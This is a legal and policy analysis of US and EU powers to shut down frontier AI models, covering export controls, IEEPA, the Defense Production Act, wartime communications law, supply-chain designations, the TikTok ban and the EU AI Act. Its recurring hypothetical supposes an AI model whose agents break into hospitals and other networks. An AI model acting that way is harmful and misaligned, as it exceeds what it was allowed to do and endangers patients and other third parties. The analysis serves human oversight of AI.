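Officials have since suggested that companies that bypass the voluntary system could face further export controls. In July, a congressman asked Kessler what authority the government had to make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. Later in the year, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The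 Cato Institute criticised his remark as a threat to punish companies under unwritten rules.

The government could make its position more predictable by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the capabilities that concern it and add them to an existing temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know which models needed a licence, although the dispute over whether access is an export would remain. Kessler did not sound eager when a Republican congressman asked about the bureau's approach, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

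Other developers had reason to take the threat seriously before any official stated it explicitly. A person familiar with the shutdown told Axios it was a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to cross the White House. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step, and no public report suggests that Commerce had sent the company a letter.

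## Could a US president order a shutdown under emergency powers?

A president could sign a shutdown order, but it would probably be hard to defend in court if it covered an American developer's service to American customers. The president has no general power to close a business in an emergency. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised it. A president who wanted to go further than the Commerce Department's export letter would also need a statute that authorised the order. Congress did not have AI models in mind when it wrote the laws that come closest to giving that authority, which are three emergency and defence laws and a procurement law that the Pentagon has already used against Anthropic.

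### Sanctions law needs a foreign connection

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most US sanctions. The US Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that to use the act, the president must declare a national emergency and identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that originates mainly outside the United States. A president can do both in a day. The government told the Court that no judge could review the declaration, and in practice Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

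Once the emergency exists, the president may "prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of property, and any dealings in it, if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in that property. That wording would easily cover a ban on providing a model to customers in a hostile country. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review.

These powers are poorly suited to shutting down a domestic service. In the Friday-evening example, nobody has traced the trouble to a foreign government. The president could declare that foreign hackers might exploit the model, but that would justify blocking foreign users much more easily than blocking users in the United States.

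Government lawyers could look for a foreign interest in the developer. SoftBank of Japan is a large investor in OpenAI, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. Courts have read "any interest" broadly, and the act can apply to American organisations. In 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that it accused of funding Hamas, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the freeze. But the act lets the president use its powers only to deal with the declared threat. In the Holy Land case, the foreign interest was also the foreign threat, whereas a Japanese company's shares in OpenAI have nothing to do with why an AI agent broke into a hospital.

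A sanctions order limited to foreigners could still become a general shutdown, as the export order did in June, if the developer could not tell foreign users from Americans. This is less likely to happen to Anthropic again. Mondaq (2026) reports that during the June dispute the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it has this information, it could block foreigners and keep serving Americans.

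### The exception for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exception in 1988, after the government had used sanctions to block foreign books and magazines. In 1994, Congress extended it to any format or means of transmission.

In 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to try to shut down TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, largely because TikTok carried films, photographs and other informational materials between countries, and the exception covers such materials. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions and not the videos, but the judges considered this an indirect way of regulating the videos.

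A developer could make much the same argument about text and images that its model sends abroad, and Harvard Law Review describes Fable 5 and its answers as arguably informational materials. The government would have a better reply than it had in the TikTok cases, because the Treasury has long read the exception for informational materials as covering only works that already exist, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. The Treasury could therefore treat the answer as a made-to-order service, closer to consulting than to selling a book. The exception also allows some export controls, which might matter if the answer were working attack code. No court has decided how the exception applies to a model's answers.

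The exception protects information crossing a border, so it would not directly protect answers sent from a server in Oregon to a customer in Texas. For those answers, the developer's main defence would be that IEEPA does not cover the transaction. The developer could also raise a First Amendment claim, since a shutdown would stop millions of people from receiving lawful information.

### Foreign technology and the Kaspersky ban

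Trump used IEEPA in May 2019 to issue Executive Order 13873, which lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information technology that a foreign adversary could exploit. The order covers only technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs, or that are subject to its jurisdiction.

The department used this power in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Officials feared that the Russian government could use the software to collect Americans' data or install malicious code. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July and stop sending updates on 29 September. Customers could legally keep using the software they had, though antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates.

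The Kaspersky ban is probably the best precedent for using IEEPA against an AI service, provided the service comes from a country such as China or Russia. Commerce could bar a Chinese developer from offering its API to Americans. A ban on a hosted model would work faster than the Kaspersky ban did, because users would have no installed copies to keep running. If the model were open-weight, however, Americans could keep the copies they already had, as Kaspersky's customers did.

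None of this applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither is under a foreign adversary's control. Harvard Law Review adds that the 2019 order covers imported technology, while the June dispute was about an exported service.

### What the tariff ruling adds

Learning Resources, decided on 20 February 2026, concerned Trump's use of IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every country. The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. Six justices held that that power did not include a power to tax. They noted that no president had found such a power in IEEPA in almost 50 years.

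The ruling makes broad use of the act riskier, but it helps a developer less than it may seem. The act's list of powers does not mention tariffs, but it does include "prohibit", and a shutdown is a prohibition. The majority gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what the act allows. A developer would have a stronger argument about whom the order targets. In the same passage, the majority described the act's powers as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company answering an American customer's question does not obviously fit either description.

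Three of the six justices, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also applied the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. They refused to exempt emergency laws, and Roberts quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". These three would probably be sceptical of a president who used a sanctions law to switch off a product that much of the economy relied on. Justice Kagan and two colleagues thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough to decide the case, and the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs. The doctrine therefore did not have a majority, and the result of an AI case would depend heavily on how strong the foreign threat was.

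### Can a law about production stop production?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, when the government needed factories to make military supplies first. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before others, if this is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes further findings that the law requires: the material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute makes these findings a condition for controlling a material's general distribution to civilians.

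A priority order requires a company to deliver something, which is almost the opposite of a shutdown. The company's other customers lose out only to the extent that it cannot serve everyone. The original act also let the government requisition property, which would have been more useful against a developer that refused to stop, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

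The power to allocate is a better fit. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using selected services or facilities. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used its allocation power to hold back exports of masks and gloves so that American hospitals could have them. The DPA can therefore stop some commercial activity, but only to save a scarce resource for a more important use, and a dangerous model is not a scarce resource that the military is trying to obtain.

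### Taking away a developer's computers

Computing capacity is scarce, however, and the military wants more of it. If the Pentagon placed a priority order with AWS for a very large number of AI chips, or Commerce directed AWS to reserve them for defence work, AWS would have to free up capacity, perhaps by taking machines away from the developer in the Friday-evening example.

This would be a clumsy way to stop a model. AWS might take the machines from other customers, unless the order named the developer's capacity. The developer could move its public service to another cloud, or postpone a training run and use those chips to keep the model online. The government would also need separate orders for developers with their own data centres. Officials could try to cover every host at once, but they would have to show a defence need for an enormous amount of computing, and it would be obvious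 that they had no such need if they left the machines idle.

A court might defer considerably to the president on how much computing the military required, but it would probably defer less if evidence showed that officials had chosen the amount to force a model offline. Even a lawful order would probably take days or weeks to draft and carry out, much longer than asking the developer to shut the model down itself.

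Congress may narrow these powers. A bill to renew the DPA would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service had found no Senate companion bill by mid-August.

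### Information, and companies that agree to stop

The DPA could be more useful for finding out where a model is running. Section 705 lets the government demand records, inspect property and take sworn testimony when it needs them to administer the act. President Biden used the DPA in his 2023 order on AI to require developers of very powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests. Critics objected that the act was for managing defence supplies, not supervising software, but Trump revoked the order before a court had settled the matter. Under a new order, the government could ask developers and cloud companies to list every site that holds a model's weights. The list would not shut a model down, but another official with the power to order a shutdown would know where to send the order.

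Another section of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements in the interest of national defence, with some protection from antitrust law. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the president used it in June 2026 to bring weapons makers together on supply problems. The section might appeal to AI developers that wanted to pause together but feared an antitrust case, though it could not force a reluctant company to join them.

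### Is the DPA still in force?

Most of the act's powers expired on 30 September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), Congress revived them that November until 30 January 2026, and later extended them to 30 September 2026. In early September 2026, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended them again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). An August draft of the extensions, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), gave the new expiry date as 11 December 2026.

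The act is therefore in force until that date, and another lapse would restrict its use. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during the 2025 lapse agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably still place priority orders under existing contracts. A few provisions never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and legal protection for companies that obey DPA orders.

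### The threat to use the DPA against Anthropic

The best-known attempt to use the DPA on a frontier developer was meant to expand the military's use of a model. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly gave the company until the end of the week to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to make it provide Claude on the military's terms.

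Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He had a point, although a government might consistently want a product and distrust its supplier. It is also doubtful that the DPA would have worked, because Commerce Department rules let a company turn down a priority order for something it does not normally supply. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a version of Claude without those limits. The Pentagon never tested that argument because it chose the supply-chain label instead.

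### Closing communications in wartime

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 contains the plainest shutdown language of the four laws. It lets the president "cause the closing" of communications facilities and have the equipment removed. The conditions depend on whether the facility uses radio or wire.

The president can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. The president can close wire facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, and it ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. In both cases the president must also judge the closure necessary for national security or defence.

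Most AI models reach their users through fibre-optic cables, so the stricter condition for wire would normally apply. A president could not meet it merely by calling a series of AI break-ins an emergency. But the United States was fighting Iran in 2026, and a president could proclaim a state of war on that basis and argue that closing a facility was necessary for defence. The statute does not clearly require the facility to have any connection to the enemy, but a judge would probably want one, especially if the target were an American company that the president disliked.

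It is also uncertain whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication. The act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, and includes the equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". The cables and routers at a data centre fit this definition well, but the servers running the model fit it less well because they generate the answer and other equipment sends it. The government could reply that nobody would receive an answer without both the servers and the transmission equipment.

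The government might not need authority over the servers themselves, because closing the cables to a data centre would cut the model off from the outside world even if the servers stayed on. This would also disconnect every other company in the building, and a model with copies in several data centres would remain available until the government had closed the connections to all of them. Cutting the connection might be enough to stop a model from attacking other networks. But the developer's staff on the site could keep using the model internally, so the order might not help if the danger came from what the developer was doing with it.

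Presidents have used section 706 for radio, notably during the Second World War, when the government took amateur stations off the air. No president appears to have used it to close part of the internet. In 2010, the Senate Homeland Security Committee argued that section 706 already gave the president nearly unchecked authority over communications networks. The committee was defending its own cybersecurity bill, which opponents had called an internet kill switch, so it had a reason to make the existing law sound drastic. A developer could also cite Learning Resources, in which three justices recently warned against finding enormous powers in old emergency laws. The government could correctly answer that the word "closing" is much clearer than "regulate".

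### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Supply-chain laws let the government refuse to buy a product it considers risky, without declaring an emergency. The Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic in March 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Hegseth formally determined on 3 March, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018, that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, that removing it was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work.

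The order left Claude available to ordinary customers, and a defence contractor could still use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Hegseth had first announced a much broader ban on 27 February, writing on social media that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic's main cloud partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all do business with the military. If Hegseth had been able to enforce that version, it might have taken Claude offline for nearly everyone without any order to Anthropic. The formal determination did not go that far, and its legal basis would have been much weaker if it had.

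Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation made under 10 U.S.C. 3252 on 27 August. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found unlawful retaliation and issued a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

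On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motives were. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military expected it to. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would force contractors to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

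Henderson's reading seems closer to what most people would understand by a supply-chain risk, but the majority's reading is the law for now. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026). In the meantime, the FASCSA order remains in force.

The majority's reasoning could create a problem for anyone who wants developers to keep a strong off switch. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it, but the law firm reports that the majority still relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. A developer that can disable its model remotely has even more control over whether it works, so the Pentagon could treat that control as a risk to military systems.

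### Comparing the four powers

In the Friday evening example, none of these laws would give the president a quick and dependable way to shut the model down for Americans. An IEEPA order would be the fastest to issue if there were evidence of a foreign threat, but it would apply most strongly to foreign users. Section 706 would be worth considering only if the country were at war or close to it. The president might well do better to send another export-control letter, despite its legal problems, or to telephone the developer.

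| Law | Target | Speed | Legal strength as a shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Transactions with a foreign interest, such as service to foreign customers or from a foreign adversary's company | Can be immediate; the Kaspersky ban took effect over about 100 days | Fairly strong against a foreign adversary's service; weak against a US developer's domestic service |
| DPA | Companies that supply goods, services or computing capacity | Probably days or weeks | Weak, because the government must be meeting a defence need |
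| Communications Act, section 706 | Radio stations and wire facilities, probably including a data centre's network connections | Can be immediate after a proclamation | Clear power to close facilities, but untested on the internet and limited to war or a threat of war for wire |
| Supply-chain designation under FASCSA | The government's own systems and contractors' work for it | Immediate in urgent cases; the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal | Upheld for excluding Claude from Pentagon work; no power over the public service |

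## What does the 2025 TikTok shutdown show?

Congress can authorize shutdowns that a president lacks the power to order alone. In 2020, judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against TikTok. Congress passed a law targeting the app in 2024, and in January 2025 it went offline for its 170 million American users shortly before the ban took effect. It came back within a day because Trump promised not to enforce the law. The companies that kept TikTok running responded very quickly to the threat of penalties, but the government had spent years preparing the ban, and Trump suspended it without asking Congress to repeal the law.

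### A law aimed at TikTok's suppliers

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, makes it unlawful for other companies to help distribute, maintain or update TikTok for users in the United States, whether through an app store or by hosting it. Hosting includes cloud computing, file storage and domain name servers. Congress did not order TikTok itself to stop, and ordinary users broke no law by opening the app. The ban would end if ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, sold the American business on terms that met the act's conditions.

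A company that violated the ban faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. If a host had kept TikTok running that first night and ten million people had opened it, the maximum penalty would have been $50 billion, close to a year's revenue at Oracle, TikTok's cloud provider. For all 170 million users, it would have been $850 billion.

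A court could have set a much lower penalty, but even a short delay was dangerous because the formula was based on the number of users, not the number of days. A host that waited until Monday to see what the new administration would do might already have owed nearly as much as one that kept hosting the app for a year.

### Years of preparation

In 2021 and 2022, ByteDance negotiated with US officials over an alternative to selling TikTok. Under its proposal, known as Project Texas, Oracle would have supervised the data passing between ByteDance and TikTok. Michigan Public's *TikTok is offline in the U.S. after Supreme Court upholds ban* (2025) reports that the proposed agreement included a "kill switch", which would have let federal officials turn TikTok off if it broke the terms.

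TikTok complained in court that the Biden administration had stopped negotiating without explaining why. According to the Supreme Court, officials had concluded that the proposal did not adequately reduce the risk, and the government had cited the difficulty of monitoring data shared with ByteDance. Officials gain little from a right to switch off a service or an AI model if they cannot tell when they need to use it.

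Congress then passed the act with large majorities in both parties, and it became law on 24 April 2024. The ban would start 270 days later, on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump's inauguration. The president could grant one extension of up to 90 days, but only by certifying to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding agreements to carry it out.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the ban

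TikTok argued that the act violated the First Amendment. It lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in December 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled against it on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case.

The Supreme Court's unsigned opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The outcome then depended largely on whether Congress had targeted the content of speech, since laws that do so rarely survive. The Court found that Congress had instead aimed to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, a concern that would be the same whatever the videos were about. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found the ban narrow enough to pass because it would end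 once ByteDance gave up control.

The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what TikTok showed its users. A law justified on that ground comes much closer to regulating content, and the justices avoided relying on the argument. They concluded that Congress would have passed the act because of concerns about data collection alone.

No justice dissented. Justice Sotomayor thought the First Amendment clearly applied, but agreed that the act did not violate it. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the act was neutral about content but voted to uphold it, partly because officials had spent years exploring alternatives before Congress chose such a dramatic remedy. The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration.

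If the government shut down an AI model because its agents were breaking into hospital computer systems, it could likewise argue that its reason had nothing to do with speech. It would have a much harder case if it objected to the model's political answers. A shutdown over instructions for a cyberattack would fall somewhere in between. But the ruling gives limited support to any emergency order, because the justices deferred to a judgment by Congress and had a record built over several years, and an official acting in an emergency would have neither.

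### Fourteen hours offline

President Biden, with one full day remaining in office, left enforcement to Trump, which did not reassure TikTok's suppliers. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Removes TikTok From App Store on iPhones and iPads* (2025), TikTok warned that it would go dark unless the administration definitively promised TikTok's most critical service providers that it would not enforce the act.

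At around 10:35 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday 18 January, users who opened TikTok saw a message that it was unavailable. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores at about the same time. The ban was due to take effect at midnight. The risk that a later administration might enforce the act was enough to take the app offline, even though no host had received a shutdown order or a penalty and the president in office did not intend to enforce it.

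TikTok may have had its own reasons for a very visible blackout. In its message to users, it blamed the law and said that Trump had promised to help. The episode therefore doesn't clearly show how quickly hosts would cut off a customer that wanted to stay online.

On Sunday morning, Trump promised an executive order confirming that there would be "no liability for any company that helped keep TikTok from going dark", according to Music Business Worldwide's *After brief shutdown, TikTok restores service in the US*. Although he was not yet president, Oracle and Akamai, which helps deliver websites and apps, restored the service. The blackout lasted about 14 hours, according to Michigan Public's *TikTok is back online in the U.S* (2025).

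Apple and Google were more cautious than Oracle. People who already had TikTok could watch videos again, but nobody could download it from the two companies' stores, update it or make purchases inside it. Engadget's *Here are the letters* says that the Justice Department wrote to both companies on 30 January and that they reportedly still worried about liability. *TikTok returns to Apple, Google app stores* (Hoffman, 2025) reported that they restored the app on 13 February, almost four weeks after Oracle had accepted a social media post as sufficient protection. Cloud providers that host an AI model could likewise disagree about when it was safe to bring it back.

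### A year of delays, then a sale

On his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the act for 75 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025), also told the Justice Department to take no action over anything companies had done since the ban began. It did not use the extension that Congress had provided.

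President Trump renewed the delay in enforcing the ban in April, June and September. On 25 September, his order *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025) approved a plan for a sale and allowed another 120 days to complete it. TikTok stayed available throughout, although the ban was still law.

The sale closed in January 2026. According to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*, Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi together own 45% of the new American company, and eight other investors own 35%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. By July, government lawyers had concluded that the administration could use TikTok again, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

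Whether the sale satisfied the act is still open to argument. The act required the president to find that the sale would end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. Two investors, Tony Tan and Garrett Reid, who own shares in the parent companies of Google and Facebook, sued in March 2026. CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* reports that they claim ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the new company. They also argue that Trump's repeated delays were unlawful.

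The investors face procedural obstacles whatever the merits of their case. They have to show that the government's actions harmed them, and they point to losses on their shares. They may also have sued too late to contest Trump's approval of the sale. According to Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*, the act gives challengers 90 days to sue and requires them to do so in a single appeals court in Washington. The government could argue that the 90 days began in September, while the investors could reply that the approval took effect only when the companies signed the final agreements.

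### Could the hosts still owe penalties?

The Justice Department sent letters to at least ten companies telling them that they had not violated the act. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the recipients, along with less obvious ones such as T-Mobile and the data-centre company Digital Realty. In many of the letters, the department also purported to be "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims over the period of non-enforcement.

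Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's national security and foreign affairs duties, and that the act was "properly read" not to intrude on those powers. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, replied that courts can read an exception into a law to avoid a constitutional problem only if its wording is ambiguous, and Congress had clearly allowed one extension, on strict conditions. The Constitution also gives Congress power over foreign commerce. In his view, Bondi's argument would let a president ignore almost any sanctions or trade law that became inconvenient.

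The department could have made the more ordinary argument that no administration pursues every violation and courts rarely force one to. That argument would justify leaving the companies alone for now, but it would not make their conduct lawful. It also fits awkwardly with the act, under which the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations and pursue confirmed ones.

Rozenshtein thinks the letters would probably not bind a future administration. The usual federal time limit for seeking civil penalties is five years, so a company that served TikTok in January 2025 could remain exposed to them until January 2030, a year after the next president takes office. The company would argue that it had relied on the attorney general's letters, and a judge might well reduce the penalty for that reason. But courts are reluctant to let an official's promise override a statute.

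Senator Tom Cotton warned the companies that they could also face shareholder lawsuits and claims by state attorneys general. In his order, Trump described any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the act as an encroachment on his powers. He is probably right that only the US attorney general can collect the act's penalties. But shareholders could instead claim that directors knowingly let their company break the law. Tan has already sued Google's parent company for board records about its decision to restore TikTok, as the journalist Charlie Savage reported.

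### Would the same method work on an AI model?

If a law made cloud companies liable for serving a named model, they would probably take it off their servers within hours. In the Friday-evening example, the three clouds would no longer have to decide whether the customer's security team or the developer's engineers were right, because no customer would be worth a penalty of that size. Their standard contracts already let them suspend a service to comply with the law.

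The method has less effect on a developer with its own data centres. App stores matter less too, because many businesses use a model through its API rather than an app. Congress would also have to decide who counts as a user. If a bank uses a model to answer questions from a million customers, that could count as one user or a million. At the TikTok law's rate of $5,000 per user, the penalty would be $5,000 or $5 billion.

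The existing act is of little use for taking a frontier AI system offline. It lets the president ban other apps only if a foreign adversary such as China or Russia controls them, which excludes those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese chatbot could meet that condition, but the act covers only services that let users view content generated by other users, which a chatbot may not do. The president must also send Congress a public report at least 30 days before deciding on a ban, and the ban starts 270 days after the decision. The process takes about ten months, much longer than the Commerce Department needed to ban Kaspersky.

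Congress could pass a law in advance that made hosts liable as soon as an official declared a model dangerous. This would work faster than the TikTok act but would lack one of that act's safeguards, the 270-day wait that gave TikTok time to take its case to the Supreme Court before the ban began. The new law would also need a different way to end a ban. ByteDance could meet the government's objection by selling TikTok, but a model that breaks into other companies' systems does not become safe under a new owner, so somebody would have to decide whether the developer had fixed it.

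If Congress again let only the attorney general enforce such a law, its effect would depend on whether the president wanted it enforced. A president who favoured the developer, or feared the economic damage of a shutdown, could send the hosts letters like Bondi's. Congress could also let states or injured companies sue, but hosts might then refuse to restore a model even after the federal government had good evidence that it was safe.

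## What can the European Union order, and how fast?

The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a frontier model from the EU market, and can fine it for refusing. Under procedural rules that took effect in August 2026, the Commission can also order an urgent ban, possibly within days, though a developer could argue that those rules go further than the law they are based on. By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had requested a withdrawal or ordered a ban. The best-known European shutdown came under a different law, when ChatGPT went offline in Italy in 2023 within two days of an order from the national data protection authority.

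The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems, which are products, such as chatbots, built on those models. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models. The act classes the most capable ones as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this category. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

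### From a warning to a withdrawal

A case can start with a "qualified alert" from the act's scientific panel to the AI Office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then choose to investigate, after informing a board of national representatives. It can also investigate without an alert.

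Employees can report their company anonymously, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its provider. However, Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the public complaint form excludes the duties of model providers. In the Friday-evening example, the customer could therefore file a formal complaint about the model if the customer had built its own AI system on it, but a hospital that the customer's agents had attacked could not.

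The Commission would usually ask for information next. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the provider to supply it by the deadline in the request. The article sets no minimum period, so the Commission could demand answers very quickly in an emergency.

Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or go straight to testing to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the new procedural rules, allows it to demand access to the weights, the source code, the servers hosting the model and anything else the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logs that would record the tests. It can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators directly, which avoids a slow call for applications.

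Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for requesting a withdrawal. Read literally, this would let the Commission ask for the more drastic measure on less evidence. A provider would object that EU measures must be proportionate, so the Commission would probably want test results first unless the danger was obvious.

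Before requesting anything, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the case. This could be the quickest way to get a partial restriction if the provider cooperates.

The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, and recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a closed-weight model, stopping supply should also cut off existing API customers. A recall would matter more for copies held by cloud companies or private licensees. It could not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Either measure would cover only the EU market, so Americans could keep using the model.

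### Does a "request" bind the developer?

A developer could argue that it may refuse a request. Article 93 makes a provider's commitments binding "by decision", but uses only the word "request" for a withdrawal. Elsewhere, the act lets the AI Office "order" changes to certain AI systems. The rules for those systems also distinguish a "simple request" for information, which a company may ignore, from a formal decision, which it must obey.

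The penalties suggest that requests under Article 93 are binding. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act's recitals, which explain its purpose, support this reading. One, reproduced by Springlex, describes requests to withdraw or recall a model as a way to make providers' obligations "enforceable". Recitals do not create duties themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law.

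The word "request" is therefore probably misleading, since a fine for refusing would make little sense if the developer were free to refuse. For the same reason, the developer should be able to challenge a request in court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the rule that EU judges can review all Commission decisions under the act, and they generally look at a measure's legal effects rather than its name. If the Commission claimed that a request was too informal to challenge, it would struggle to justify a fine for ignoring it.

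### What if the developer pays and carries on?

A fine of 3% of annual worldwide turnover equals about 11 days of a company's revenue. For a developer with a turnover of €73 billion, it would be €2.19 billion. The developer might still pay the fine rather than comply if its European customers were worth more than that, or if it expected to lose them permanently to a competitor.

The EU usually deals with this problem through periodic penalty payments, which a company owes for every day it disobeys. Article 101 mentions these payments when it explains how to calculate the amount, and the new procedural rules mention them when setting time limits, but neither text gives the Commission power to impose them on the provider of a general-purpose model. The mentions look like a drafting mistake, and a court is unlikely to read them as creating a new penalty.

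The Commission could fine the developer again for continuing to refuse. It would first have to send new preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer would probably object that this punished the same offence twice, and the Commission would answer that a further period of refusal was a new offence.

Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission could not use it to order an unrelated data-centre operator to switch off the developer's servers. It could still ask the cloud companies to help. AWS's standard terms, for example, allow AWS to drop a customer at a government's request. Alternatively, the Commission could act against the developer's own chatbot as an AI system, for which it has stronger powers but fewer rules to enforce.

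### An urgent ban

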